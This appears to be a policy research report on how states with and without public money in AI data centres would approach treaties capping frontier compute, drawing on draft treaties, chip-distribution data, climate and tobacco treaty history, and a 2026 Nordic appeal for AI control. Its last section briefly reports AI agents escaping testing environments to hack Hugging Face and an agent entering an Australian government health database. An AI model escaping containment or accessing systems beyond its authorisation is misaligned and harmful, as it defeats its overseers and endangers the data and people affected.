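# Investor and non-investor states in bargaining over limits on frontier AI compute

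## What would a cap on frontier compute limit, and which states have public money at stake?

Frontier compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. A compute cap would be an agreed limit on the size of a single training run, on the total stock of AI chips, or on how fast either may grow. Governments have never held talks on one, as far as the public record shows. Researchers have drafted treaties, though, and the drafts are specific enough to work out whose money each version would put at risk.

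Some governments have put a great deal of public money into AI compute and most have put in almost none. A government's *public stake* is what the government itself would lose if AI compute earned less: equity, loans, guarantees, subsidies, state-owned facilities, or revenue it is counting on. An investor state has a large public stake in building AI compute, and a non-investor state has little or none. (Latecomers, which have little compute today but hope to build it, may be non-investors for now without intending to stay that way.)

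### Training, inference and the reason to count chips

AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text or other data, and the chips adjust the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs improve. Training a frontier model takes thousands of tightly connected chips running for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and much smaller groups of chips can do it. Developers also train finished models further, which they call post-training.

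The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. Chips are rated by speed, in FLOP per second. Researchers usually measure them against Nvidia's H100, which performs just under 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts it at around 20 million.

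The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, sets thresholds at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a paper by MIRI researchers, calculates that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one. By the same arithmetic, a thousand H100s would reach the higher threshold in under two weeks.

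Limits on frontier AI would target chips rather than algorithms, data or people mostly because chips are physical objects. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that compute is a bounded physical resource, so governments can track where it is and who owns it in a way they cannot with data. The supply chain is also very narrow. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Large sites are hard to hide, too. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

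There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from a research group that tracks the industry, includes an estimate that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute. Many chips are therefore already missing from official records, despite US efforts to enforce export controls. Second, algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at a fixed limit would match one that had previously needed 27 times as much compute. A cap set in FLOP therefore becomes less restrictive over time unless someone keeps lowering it or slows the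 research.

### Three kinds of cap and who pays for each

If states banned training runs above some size but left inference alone, the direct losers would be the companies that train at that scale, because their next models would be illegal. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and You (May 2026) argued that frontier developers did not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Chip owners could continue renting their chips to people who want to run existing models.

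The landlord would still lose something. Training needs much faster links between chips than inference does (at least with 2025 methods), so some expensive networking would go unused. If the biggest training customers all left the market at once, rents would also fall for everyone. How far they would fall depends on how much people would pay to run models that never get any bigger, which is hard to predict.

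A cap on the stock of chips would directly affect owners who rent out data centres and the states that host them. A cap below the number of chips already installed would force owners to switch some off. A cap at the present number would block every planned data centre but might make existing ones more valuable, because nobody could build a competitor. It could therefore benefit a government with a running facility and hurt one that has spent the same amount on a building site and a grid connection. Chip makers would lose all sales except replacements, which would continue because AI chips typically last only a few years.

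A cap on growth mainly affects planned computing capacity rather than what already exists. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and an agreement could hold that to a slower rate. This might have little effect at first, because chip production is already a binding constraint on the buildout and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A limit near the growth that today's factories can support would begin to constrain growth only when new factories opened, and it would affect suppliers first.

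For owners of planned data centres, a growth cap works much like a delay. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its life and loses about $550 million, or 5.5 percent, for each year it opens late. That figure assumes one site is late while the rest of the market is unaffected. If an agreement delayed every site, chips would be scarcer and rents higher, so the loss per site would probably be smaller. A project that never gets its chips, however, loses far more than 5.5 percent.

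### Two draft treaties

The drafts show how much depends on wording. Both set their main limit at 10^24 FLOP, and they would hit quite different people.

The older one is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote with Akash Wasil. It sets a Danger Threshold at 10^21 FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Between the two, states must regulate developers and users. Above the Moratorium Threshold, each state must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems, civilian or military. Because the ban covers possession and use, it limits inference as well as training, and nobody may run a model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to make. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. A data centre that makes its money by running them would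 lose that business immediately, even if it had never trained anything.

Miotti's draft provides for few institutions. States would report their own large concentrations of advanced hardware, meet in Geneva at least once a year, and negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could adjust the thresholds. The draft gives no state a special role. It also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which leaves open how to count the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that developers now mostly use. These details are now mainly of historical interest, but the breadth of the prohibition shows how broad a "compute cap" can be.

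MIRI's draft, from November 2025, is much longer and milder in one important way. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Existing models may keep running. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared facility where inspectors can check how the chips are being used. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres stay where they are.

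So this looks like the training cap that spares the landlords. It mostly is, with three qualifications. If inspectors cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must power them off, and Scher and colleagues concede that the technology for checking remotely is immature. The governing council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion", which amounts to an optional growth cap. And the draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. A state that lives by selling each new generation of chips would find little comfort in learning that the treaty was formally about training. (Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying chips or halting production. They decided that monitoring made this unnecessary.)

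The 10^24 FLOP limit would also affect more than a few giant companies. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it a little below the frontier; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed AI projects, lists A.X K1, a language model that a consortium led by SK Telecom built with grants from the South Korean government. The model uses 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the standard rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, double the limit. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 chips. A government with a fairly modest programme can therefore have something to lose from a training cap this low.

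MIRI's draft gives decisions to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body that runs the system. A laboratory in Seoul or Paris that wanted to do a run in the monitored band would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power lies, and leave room for other members later.

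*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training thresholds but would run the cap through a council of 15. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats, and the other parties would elect states to the remaining ten. The council would decide most questions by majority vote. The two leading builders would then have two of the 15 votes, instead of a joint veto, over rules that apply mainly to them.

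### Where the chips are

The newest estimate, made by Epoch AI in October 2026 from customs records and production data, is that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 2025 shares of about 75 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China, with the European Union under 5 percent. Their US and Chinese figures come from a count of known clusters rather than trade records, so they are not expected to match Epoch AI's exactly, but both sources rank the United States first and China second.

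A map made by researchers at the University of Oxford looks very different. iAfrica reported that they counted 26 AI data centres in the United States and 22 in China, followed by 7 in Germany and 6 in Singapore. The United States and China look nearly equal because of how the researchers counted. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* explains that they went through the cloud regions of nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. A region counts once however many chips it holds, and a private site such as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, doesn't count at all.

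The two approaches disagree about some middling countries. South Korea and Australia have four AI data centres each in the Oxford count, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues list both among American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Both can be right. The capacity figures are more relevant to a ban on huge training runs, while the Oxford count better indicates how many governments would face inspections under a monitoring rule that starts at 16 chips.

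Neither map shows public money.

### Whose public money

In the United States, the leading builder by a wide margin, the money is mostly private. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The federal government's stake is indirect, through growth and taxes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. The government's stake could become more direct. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported in June that federal shareholdings were possible.

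China is close to the reverse. It has far less compute, but the state has paid for much more of the effort. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put public support for the supply chain at more than $150 billion since 2014, with a further package in 2024 worth as much as $47.5 billion. Ranking states by chips would give a different order from ranking them by public stake, which is the measure of how much treasury money depends on the outcome.

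Some states high on that second list barely figure in discussions of the AI race. In the CNAS index, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed government-backed AI investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 percent. These totals combine money that governments have spent, contracted and merely announced, so they overstate what has been built. But Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, with a listed budget of $3.54 billion, is in operation with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips on Oracle's cloud platform. A host like Abu Dhabi sells or allocates computing time, so it would care much more about a limit on chips than about a limit on others' training runs.

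Sovereign funds also buy abroad. AsianInvestor's *News Hub* (2026) reported that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was considering a $6.3 billion AI data centre in Japan. CairoScene's *Kuwait Investment Authority to Acquire 80% Stake in xScale* reported that Kuwait's state fund is to buy 80 percent of xScale, a portfolio of data centres in Dublin, Frankfurt, London and Paris. It is unclear how much of that space holds AI chips. If a treaty idled one of these sites, Kuwait would take most of the financial loss. The host government would lose tax revenue and jobs, and would have to use its own law to shut the site down.

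The state that hosts a data centre, the state that funds it and the state with legal authority over its operator can be three different parties in the bargaining. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 percent of them by value, and 56 percent among those with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and more than a third of the value had no identifiable operator.

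A passive shareholder is less exposed. Norway's government pension fund owns small stakes in thousands of listed companies worldwide, so a cap that hurt chip and cloud companies would hurt Norwegian savings. But the fund doesn't run a data centre, and it can sell its shares, while the owner of a half-built campus can't sell quickly. Kuwait is moving away from passive shareholding. Besides the xScale purchase, its fund is an anchor investor in a $10 billion AI infrastructure company set up by the investment firm KKR, according to Zawya's *KKR launches $10bln AI infrastructure company with Nvidia, Vistra*.

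Taiwan and the Netherlands have few AI data centres, but a cap on chip production would affect them first because of what they supply. In the Oxford count, the two combined have fewer AI data centres than South Africa, which has four. TSMC's plants in Taiwan make almost every leading AI chip, and they cannot do so without machines from the Dutch company ASML. How much of the loss would reach the two governments depends on taxes and shareholdings, which data centre maps do not measure. Taiwan also might not get to sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, to which it is not a party. Although Taiwan's economy is among the most exposed, it would then be following rules it had no formal part in writing.

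Most states are in none of these positions. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reported that the Oxford researchers found AI data centres in only 32 countries, which leaves about 160 with none. Some countries behind the leaders are spending to catch up. India subsidises AI infrastructure, and Brazil has pledged $4 billion. South Africa is the only African country on the Oxford list, and foreign companies own its facilities. Its own public efforts are comparatively small. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a shared computing service for African researchers. Even so, at 2025 prices the whole grant would buy about 130 H100s, which by the arithmetic above could reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly three months. Under MIRI's draft, the university might well have to declare its servers to inspectors.

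## How does a public stake change what a government wants from a negotiation?

Most of the theory on this question comes from pollution treaties, where the states that a limit would cost the most are often not the ones that the pollution hurts most. An older approach treats each state as a single actor that weighs harm against cost. A newer approach explains a government's position by starting with the owners of assets that a treaty would make worthless.

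### Harm against cost

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, classify states by two things. Ecological vulnerability is how badly the pollution harms a state, and abatement cost is what the state would have to spend to reduce it. They express the cost as a share of the economy, because a billion dollars is a heavier burden on a small country than on a large one. Rating each state high or low on both gives four groups:

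| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers ask for the strictest rules and draggers for the weakest. Bystanders and intermediates should both fall in between. Bystanders could cut their emissions cheaply but have little reason to, while intermediates badly want the problem solved but would find their share of the solution expensive.

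The theory was first tested on two negotiations from the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol (1987) limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the test used skin cancer rates as a measure of vulnerability. The Helsinki Protocol (1985) committed its members to cut emissions of sulphur, a cause of acid rain, by 30 percent. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta 2002), a later restatement of the theory, reports that the ozone predictions were largely correct. For acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected. The other three groups were mostly passive, though under the theory they had quite different reasons to act.

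A third test went worse. In 1995 Rowlands used the same approach to predict whether each of 24 countries would push for an agreement to limit climate change, resist one or stay passive. He got 11 right, a small improvement on the eight or so expected from guessing at random among the three answers. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer the theory only as a first approximation.

A cap on compute would cost the United Arab Emirates or China a lot, but would cost very little to most of the roughly 160 countries without an AI data centre. Vulnerability is harder to assess. The worst harm a cap might prevent, people losing control of a very capable AI system, would affect everybody, so if governments agreed about the danger, they would all belong in the same column of the table. We can therefore infer a government's row from its stake, but not its column. In the right-hand column, investor states are intermediates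 and non-investors are pushers. In the left-hand column, investors are draggers and non-investors are bystanders, who might sign a treaty but wouldn't spend much effort getting one.

A government's position depends partly on what it believes, and beliefs can change quickly. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. Costs can change too. States accepted stricter rules on ozone-destroying chemicals when replacing them became cheaper, and states that hoped to sell pollution-control technology favoured strict rules from the start. A country that profits from selling chip-monitoring equipment might likewise favour a strict compute cap, although that market barely exists.

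### Whose assets lose value

Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) argue in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* that other scholars have paid too much attention to free riding between states and too little to asset owners. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, make climate change worse. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value because of it. Strict climate policy lowers the value of climate-forcing assets and protects climate-vulnerable ones, and weak policy does the reverse, so their owners fight over policy.

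In this theory, owners' political power changes with the value of their assets. Rich industries can pay for lobbying, and politicians are reluctant to damage an important industry even if nobody lobbies them. A policy that shrinks an industry therefore weakens its opposition to the next policy. A company may eventually switch sides when its holdings change, as some car manufacturers did once they expected to profit from electric vehicles. If enough owners switch, the government may change its position too.

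Owners fight hardest when the asset is central to their lives and might lose all its value, which Colgan and colleagues call existential politics. It also matters whether owners can move their wealth into something else. Saudi Arabia could hardly leave the oil business without an enormous loss. Norway has oil too, but it has converted much of the wealth into a fund that can hold other assets, and its government is relatively friendly to climate policy. Colgan and colleagues also credit Norwegian culture for its stance. A government with a half-built AI campus is in a position closer to Saudi Arabia's than to Norway's.

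Some features of compute weaken the comparison. Oil reserves can sit in the ground for decades, whereas AI chips last only a few years. A government that stopped buying chips would have little left to protect by the end of the decade, so its position could change much faster than Saudi Arabia's. Data centres also matter less to the places around them than coal does. Colgan and colleagues describe Bełchatów, a Polish coal town of 60,000 people where one company directly employs 8,000 and the town's logo is an "on" button. A data centre seems unlikely to inspire that kind of local attachment, though a national AI programme might inspire a fair amount of pride in the ministry that runs it.

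The AI counterpart to coastal property is also hard to identify. Workers and firms whose income AI would reduce are one candidate, but many of them use AI and may not yet know whether they stand to gain or lose. Owners of vulnerable assets were slow to organise on climate too. Green's later book, *Existential Politics*, describes the owners of green assets as fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil assets.

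The distinction between free riding and obstruction is probably the most useful part of this theory. A free rider wants everyone else to accept a limit while it stays outside, whereas an obstructionist wants no limit on anyone. Colgan and colleagues class Saudi Arabia as an obstructionist. It worked to undermine a scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C because emission cuts anywhere reduce demand for its oil.

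Investors in compute would not all behave like Saudi Arabia. If most states capped their chips and one host of data centres stayed out, computing power would become scarcer elsewhere and the host could charge more for its own. The host would then have good reason to want a cap for others, provided that it could keep buying chips and its customers could still use them. Suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, however, lose sales if other countries buy fewer chips, whether or not they have signed a treaty themselves. So one would expect hosts to free ride and suppliers to obstruct, and a treaty would need different remedies for each.

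### Money already spent

Neither theory includes how much a government has already spent, and for a rational government that is correct. Suppose a government has spent $10 billion on a data centre that will earn $12 billion from now on, after running costs. A cap that reduces those earnings to $4 billion would cost the government $8 billion, and the loss would be the same if the data centre had cost $2 billion or $20 billion to build. The original spending is a sunk cost, meaning that no decision can now recover it.

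A government's stake in an unfinished project also depends on how much money is still to be spent. If a site needs another $6 billion and would then earn $8 billion, cancelling it loses only $2 billion, however much has already been spent. A government halfway through a building programme may therefore have a smaller stake than its announcements suggest.

A government that borrowed to build its data centre owes the same amount with or without a cap. The cap reduces the revenue it meant to use for repayments, but the $8 billion already includes that loss, so adding the debt would count it twice. The government may also face further costs if it has to raise taxes quickly or pay more to borrow. A loan guarantee can add a new loss, because it costs the government nothing as long as the borrower pays. If a cap bankrupts a private builder whose $5 billion loan the government has guaranteed, the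 government may owe up to $5 billion that it would not otherwise have paid.

Limits on compute can also embarrass the politicians who backed the investment. A minister who opened a national AI campus last year will not want to explain why it is idle. This embarrassment hurts the minister, and perhaps the party, while the country as a whole may be better off. But it can matter a good deal to the government's position, because ministers make the decision.

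Politicians may also make the mistake of caring about sunk costs. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them more inclined than other people to increase their commitment after a loss. Two of the researchers describe the set-up in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018). Several hundred politicians and several thousand citizens read about a government loan scheme for small businesses that had not recovered its original investment, then chose whether to extend it with more money. The researchers varied the size of the shortfall and told some participants that the media wanted to know their decision a month before an election. Politicians voted for the extension far more often than citizens did, and larger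 losses did not deter them.

This is decent evidence that elected politicians are bad at ending programmes, though it is less clear why. Some of the gap between politicians and citizens could exist because politicians like government programmes more. A rational person would also ignore the size of a past loss if it revealed nothing about the future. And a struggling loan scheme is very different from a treaty on AI, where a government could blame the other signatories. Still, sunk costs seem more likely to make governments resist a cap than welcome one.

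### A rule and a worked example

The two theories fit into a simple rule for what a government gains from a cap, compared with having no cap at all:

**net gain = avoided harm − lost returns + position effect**

Avoided harm is the damage the government thinks the cap would prevent. Lost returns are the future earnings it would give up, counted as above. The position effect is what a state gains or loses because a cap fixes its rank relative to rivals. Colgan and colleagues mention a similar effect among companies, where a polluter may support a green policy that hurts its competitors more than it hurts the polluter.

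This invented example has twelve states and uses arbitrary units. The leading investor has the most compute and is ahead in AI. The host investor has put public money into data centres and rents them out, but is not in the AI race itself. The other ten have invested almost nothing.

| | Avoided harm | Lost returns | Position effect | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading investor | 60 | 100 | +25 | −15 |
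| Host investor | 21 | 35 | 0 | −14 |
| Each of ten non-investors | 15 | 2 | −3 | +10 |
| All twelve states | 231 | 155 | −5 | +71 |

The cap would make the twelve states better off by 71 units in total, and yet both investors refuse it. Since they own nearly all the compute, there is not much left for the other ten to agree on. (Their combined loss is only 29, which leaves room for exemptions or payments.)

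Modest changes to these figures reverse which states support the cap. The leader accepts if its position gain is above 40 instead of 25, because 60 − 100 + 40 is zero. Its gain could be that large if it expected a rival to overtake it soon. A non-investor refuses if its position loss is above 13, because 15 − 2 − 13 is zero. A loss that large is plausible for a country that owns no chips today but whose plans for economic growth depend on having them in ten years. With both changes, the rule predicts that the biggest investor supports the cap and a state with no investments opposes it, so whether a state has invested does not by itself determine whether it supports a cap.

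Whether the position effect is positive or negative depends on the kind of cap. Freezing the American and Chinese stocks of chips would preserve the large American advantage. Limiting training runs to a size both countries can reach would remove much of it, because the leader could do more runs than its rival but not bigger ones. The race would also continue under such a limit, since algorithms would keep improving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months, which is a small lead to protect with a treaty that leaves other routes open. A leader might reasonably change the table's +25 to −25, which would make its net gain −65.

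### Beliefs, allies and ministries

Avoided harm is the least certain number in the example and may also be the most important. Suppose the leader got 60 by estimating that the cap would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by six percentage points and valuing the catastrophe at a loss of 1,000. If it estimated eight points, avoided harm would rise to 80 and its net gain would rise from −15 to +5. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe to within two percentage points. Two governments with identical data centres could disagree by far more than that, and would then want opposite things from the same negotiation.

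Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. They consider two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The benefit of winning safely is 1, and the harm from losing control is C, which can be much larger than 1. The other variables are the capability gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Past investment enters the model only insofar as computing power contributes to the capability gap.

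If both governments think C is high enough, both pause out of self-interest. If both think it is low, both race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. In between, sometimes each would pause if it could trust the other to do so, and sometimes the frontrunner prefers to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. The state with the most compute is therefore not necessarily the hardest to persuade.

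Suppose a state is certain to beat its rival by racing and gets nothing if it pauses. Racing gives it an 85 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 15 percent chance of losing C, so it should pause only if C is more than about 5.7, meaning that it considers losing control nearly six times as bad as winning is good. The thresholds in the full model vary with the gap and the other variables, but this simplified case gives some idea of how bad a state must believe losing control to be before it should pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They cite open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what a cabinet believes.

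Finke also expects beliefs to affect which terms governments accept. States that feared nuclear war agreed to inspections that they might otherwise have considered expensive or an insult to their sovereignty. Finke assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be about as worried as governments in the 1960s were about nuclear war. That is reasonable for states that are already negotiating, but it leaves open whether investor states would negotiate at all.

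Allies can also change a government's position, whatever its own costs and benefits. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta discuss a 1997 study in which Kawashima interviewed experts about climate policy in five rich countries. American interviewees stressed the cost of cutting emissions, as the theory would suggest. But pressure within the European Union had influenced British policy, and Japan wanted to play an active international role. In the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, individual leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the scientific evidence. For compute, the dependence on allies could be much greater. A host investor whose data centres run on American chips would find it difficult to refuse a cap that the US government wanted, or to campaign for one that it opposed.

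Departments within a government want different things. According to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's 1994 article, Britain's environment department was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Predicting the British position from costs and damage would have required knowing whose estimates counted.

The best-documented case of a public stake influencing a treaty negotiation concerns tobacco. Japan's government owned two-thirds of Japan Tobacco, one of the world's largest cigarette companies, until 2002, and half of it afterwards. Assunta and Chapman (2006), in *Health treaty dilution*, followed the Japanese delegation through the six sessions that negotiated the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty between 2000 and 2003. The delegation grew from 7 people to 20. The finance ministry, which has influence over Japan Tobacco, sent nobody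 to the first two sessions, but it sent as many people as the health ministry to the last.

The Japanese delegation's proposals closely resembled the tobacco company's. The delegation called for the deletion of text at least 35 times and used the word "appropriate" at least 34 times, usually to turn a duty into an option. A mandatory picture warning on cigarette packets became one that governments "may" use. Because the talks ran on consensus, a single reluctant state could get many of these changes accepted. Japan was then among the first 20 countries to ratify the treaty, and a senior official wrote that complying would require no new law or spending. If compute talks went the same way, an investor state might first weaken the agreement until it required little of that state, then sign early.

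Assunta and Chapman were both active in tobacco control campaigns, and their evidence allows other explanations for Japan's resistance. A former WHO official told them that Japan takes the same position on food and medicines, where it owns no company like Japan Tobacco. Observers also thought the United States and Germany were working against the treaty, although the tobacco companies based there were private. State ownership may have strengthened Japan's resistance, but governments can evidently defend industries they don't own.

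Other tobacco countries fit the simple prediction even less well. *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"*, a study of Zimbabwe's accession, describes Brazil as instrumental in creating the treaty despite being one of the world's largest producers. Brazil exported most of its crop, so measures to reduce smoking at home did little damage to its earnings. Zimbabwe long opposed the treaty but eventually joined, apparently to defend its tobacco interests as a member. Ethiopia took 11 years to ratify the treaty after signing it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists the government's ownership of the national tobacco company among the causes of the delay, along with a lack of political commitment.

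How a state organises its ownership may account for some of these differences. In *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016) compare two views of state-owned tobacco companies, and offer China and Thailand as contrasting examples. One view is that such companies always conflict with public health, and the other is that institutions can make the conflict better or worse. They recommend that governments separate oversight of the company from tobacco control by law, and raise the possibility of giving state companies the new goal of selling less tobacco. For compute, a government could similarly keep the ministry that owns the data centres from writing the country's position on a cap, or tell a state-owned operator to earn its money from work that a cap would allow. A government can give that order to its own company more easily than to a private one, so in this respect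 a public stake could make a cap easier to accept.

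## Have states without compute investments asked for caps?

The theories above suggest that a government with no money in data centres should ask for a compute cap if it thinks frontier AI is dangerous. Governments had several good chances to do so in the autumn of 2026, and recent events had given them reason to worry. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality.

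Groups of governments signed two declarations on frontier AI that autumn, and neither includes a compute cap. Published summaries of what 17 governments said at the United Nations contain no request for one either. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, so a request could be in a speech that the summaries leave out. The requests these governments did make are fairly clear and give some idea of how they would approach a negotiation on compute.

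### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on 21 September, the day before the General Assembly's debate began. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
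2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

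None of these is a compute cap. The proposed institution comes closest, but its threshold would depend on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, rather than on how much compute was used to train it. Crossing that threshold would only trigger a meeting. Still, a cap would need an international body capable of verification, so a government that wanted a cap eventually might sensibly start with this institution.

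Støre came nearer to asking for a limit in his own remarks. In the Finnish announcement of the launch, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he stressed that development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it. Stubb seemed less keen. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) reports that he told Norwegian journalists the options were to compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he preferred to cooperate. In the Finnish version of the remark, the last option is to withdraw, so he may not have been rejecting a slowdown. The text that other leaders signed mentions pace only as something that scientists and executives are warning about.

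### Who signed it

The launch list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the appeal remains open to others. The 20 countries at the launch had very different stakes in compute:

| Stake in AI compute | Signatories |
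|---|---|
| Large public investor | United Arab Emirates |
| Supplier of chip-making machines | Netherlands |
| Passive shareholder in AI companies | Norway |
| Four or more AI data centres, with a small or unclear public stake | Australia, Germany, Singapore, South Africa |
| Small or unclear stake of any kind | Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Spain, Türkiye |

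The bottom row groups Kenya and Moldova with Canada, which has clear ambitions to build compute. But most of the signatories can't be big public investors. In the CNAS index of government-backed projects, ten governments account for about 90 percent of the money. One of the ten, Japan, did not sign, so at least 11 of the 20 signatories are outside that group.

The Emirates could sign the appeal and lose almost no returns, because most of the duties in it would fall on the companies that build frontier models and Abu Dhabi could go on renting out chips as before. Nearly every other signatory would also lose almost nothing, whether or not it has data centres. The list of signatories therefore doesn't show which governments would accept a cap and which would fight one. Støre and Stubb also wanted as many signatories as possible, and asking for limits on chips would presumably have lost them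 a few.

A state's absence from the signatories is also hard to interpret. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the notable non-signatories. These states seem to have a lot to lose, but Britain, France and Japan signed a rather similar declaration in Paris seven weeks later. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was also saying that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

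The way Støre and Stubb recruited signatories makes it even harder to generalise. Digi.no reported that the two agreed to front the appeal at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, that was officially about the Arctic. They then had a hectic week of phone calls before the General Assembly. Eleven of the 20 countries are European, not counting Türkiye, probably because of who attended the dinner and who answered the calls. The list doesn't show whether an absent government refused to sign or was never called.

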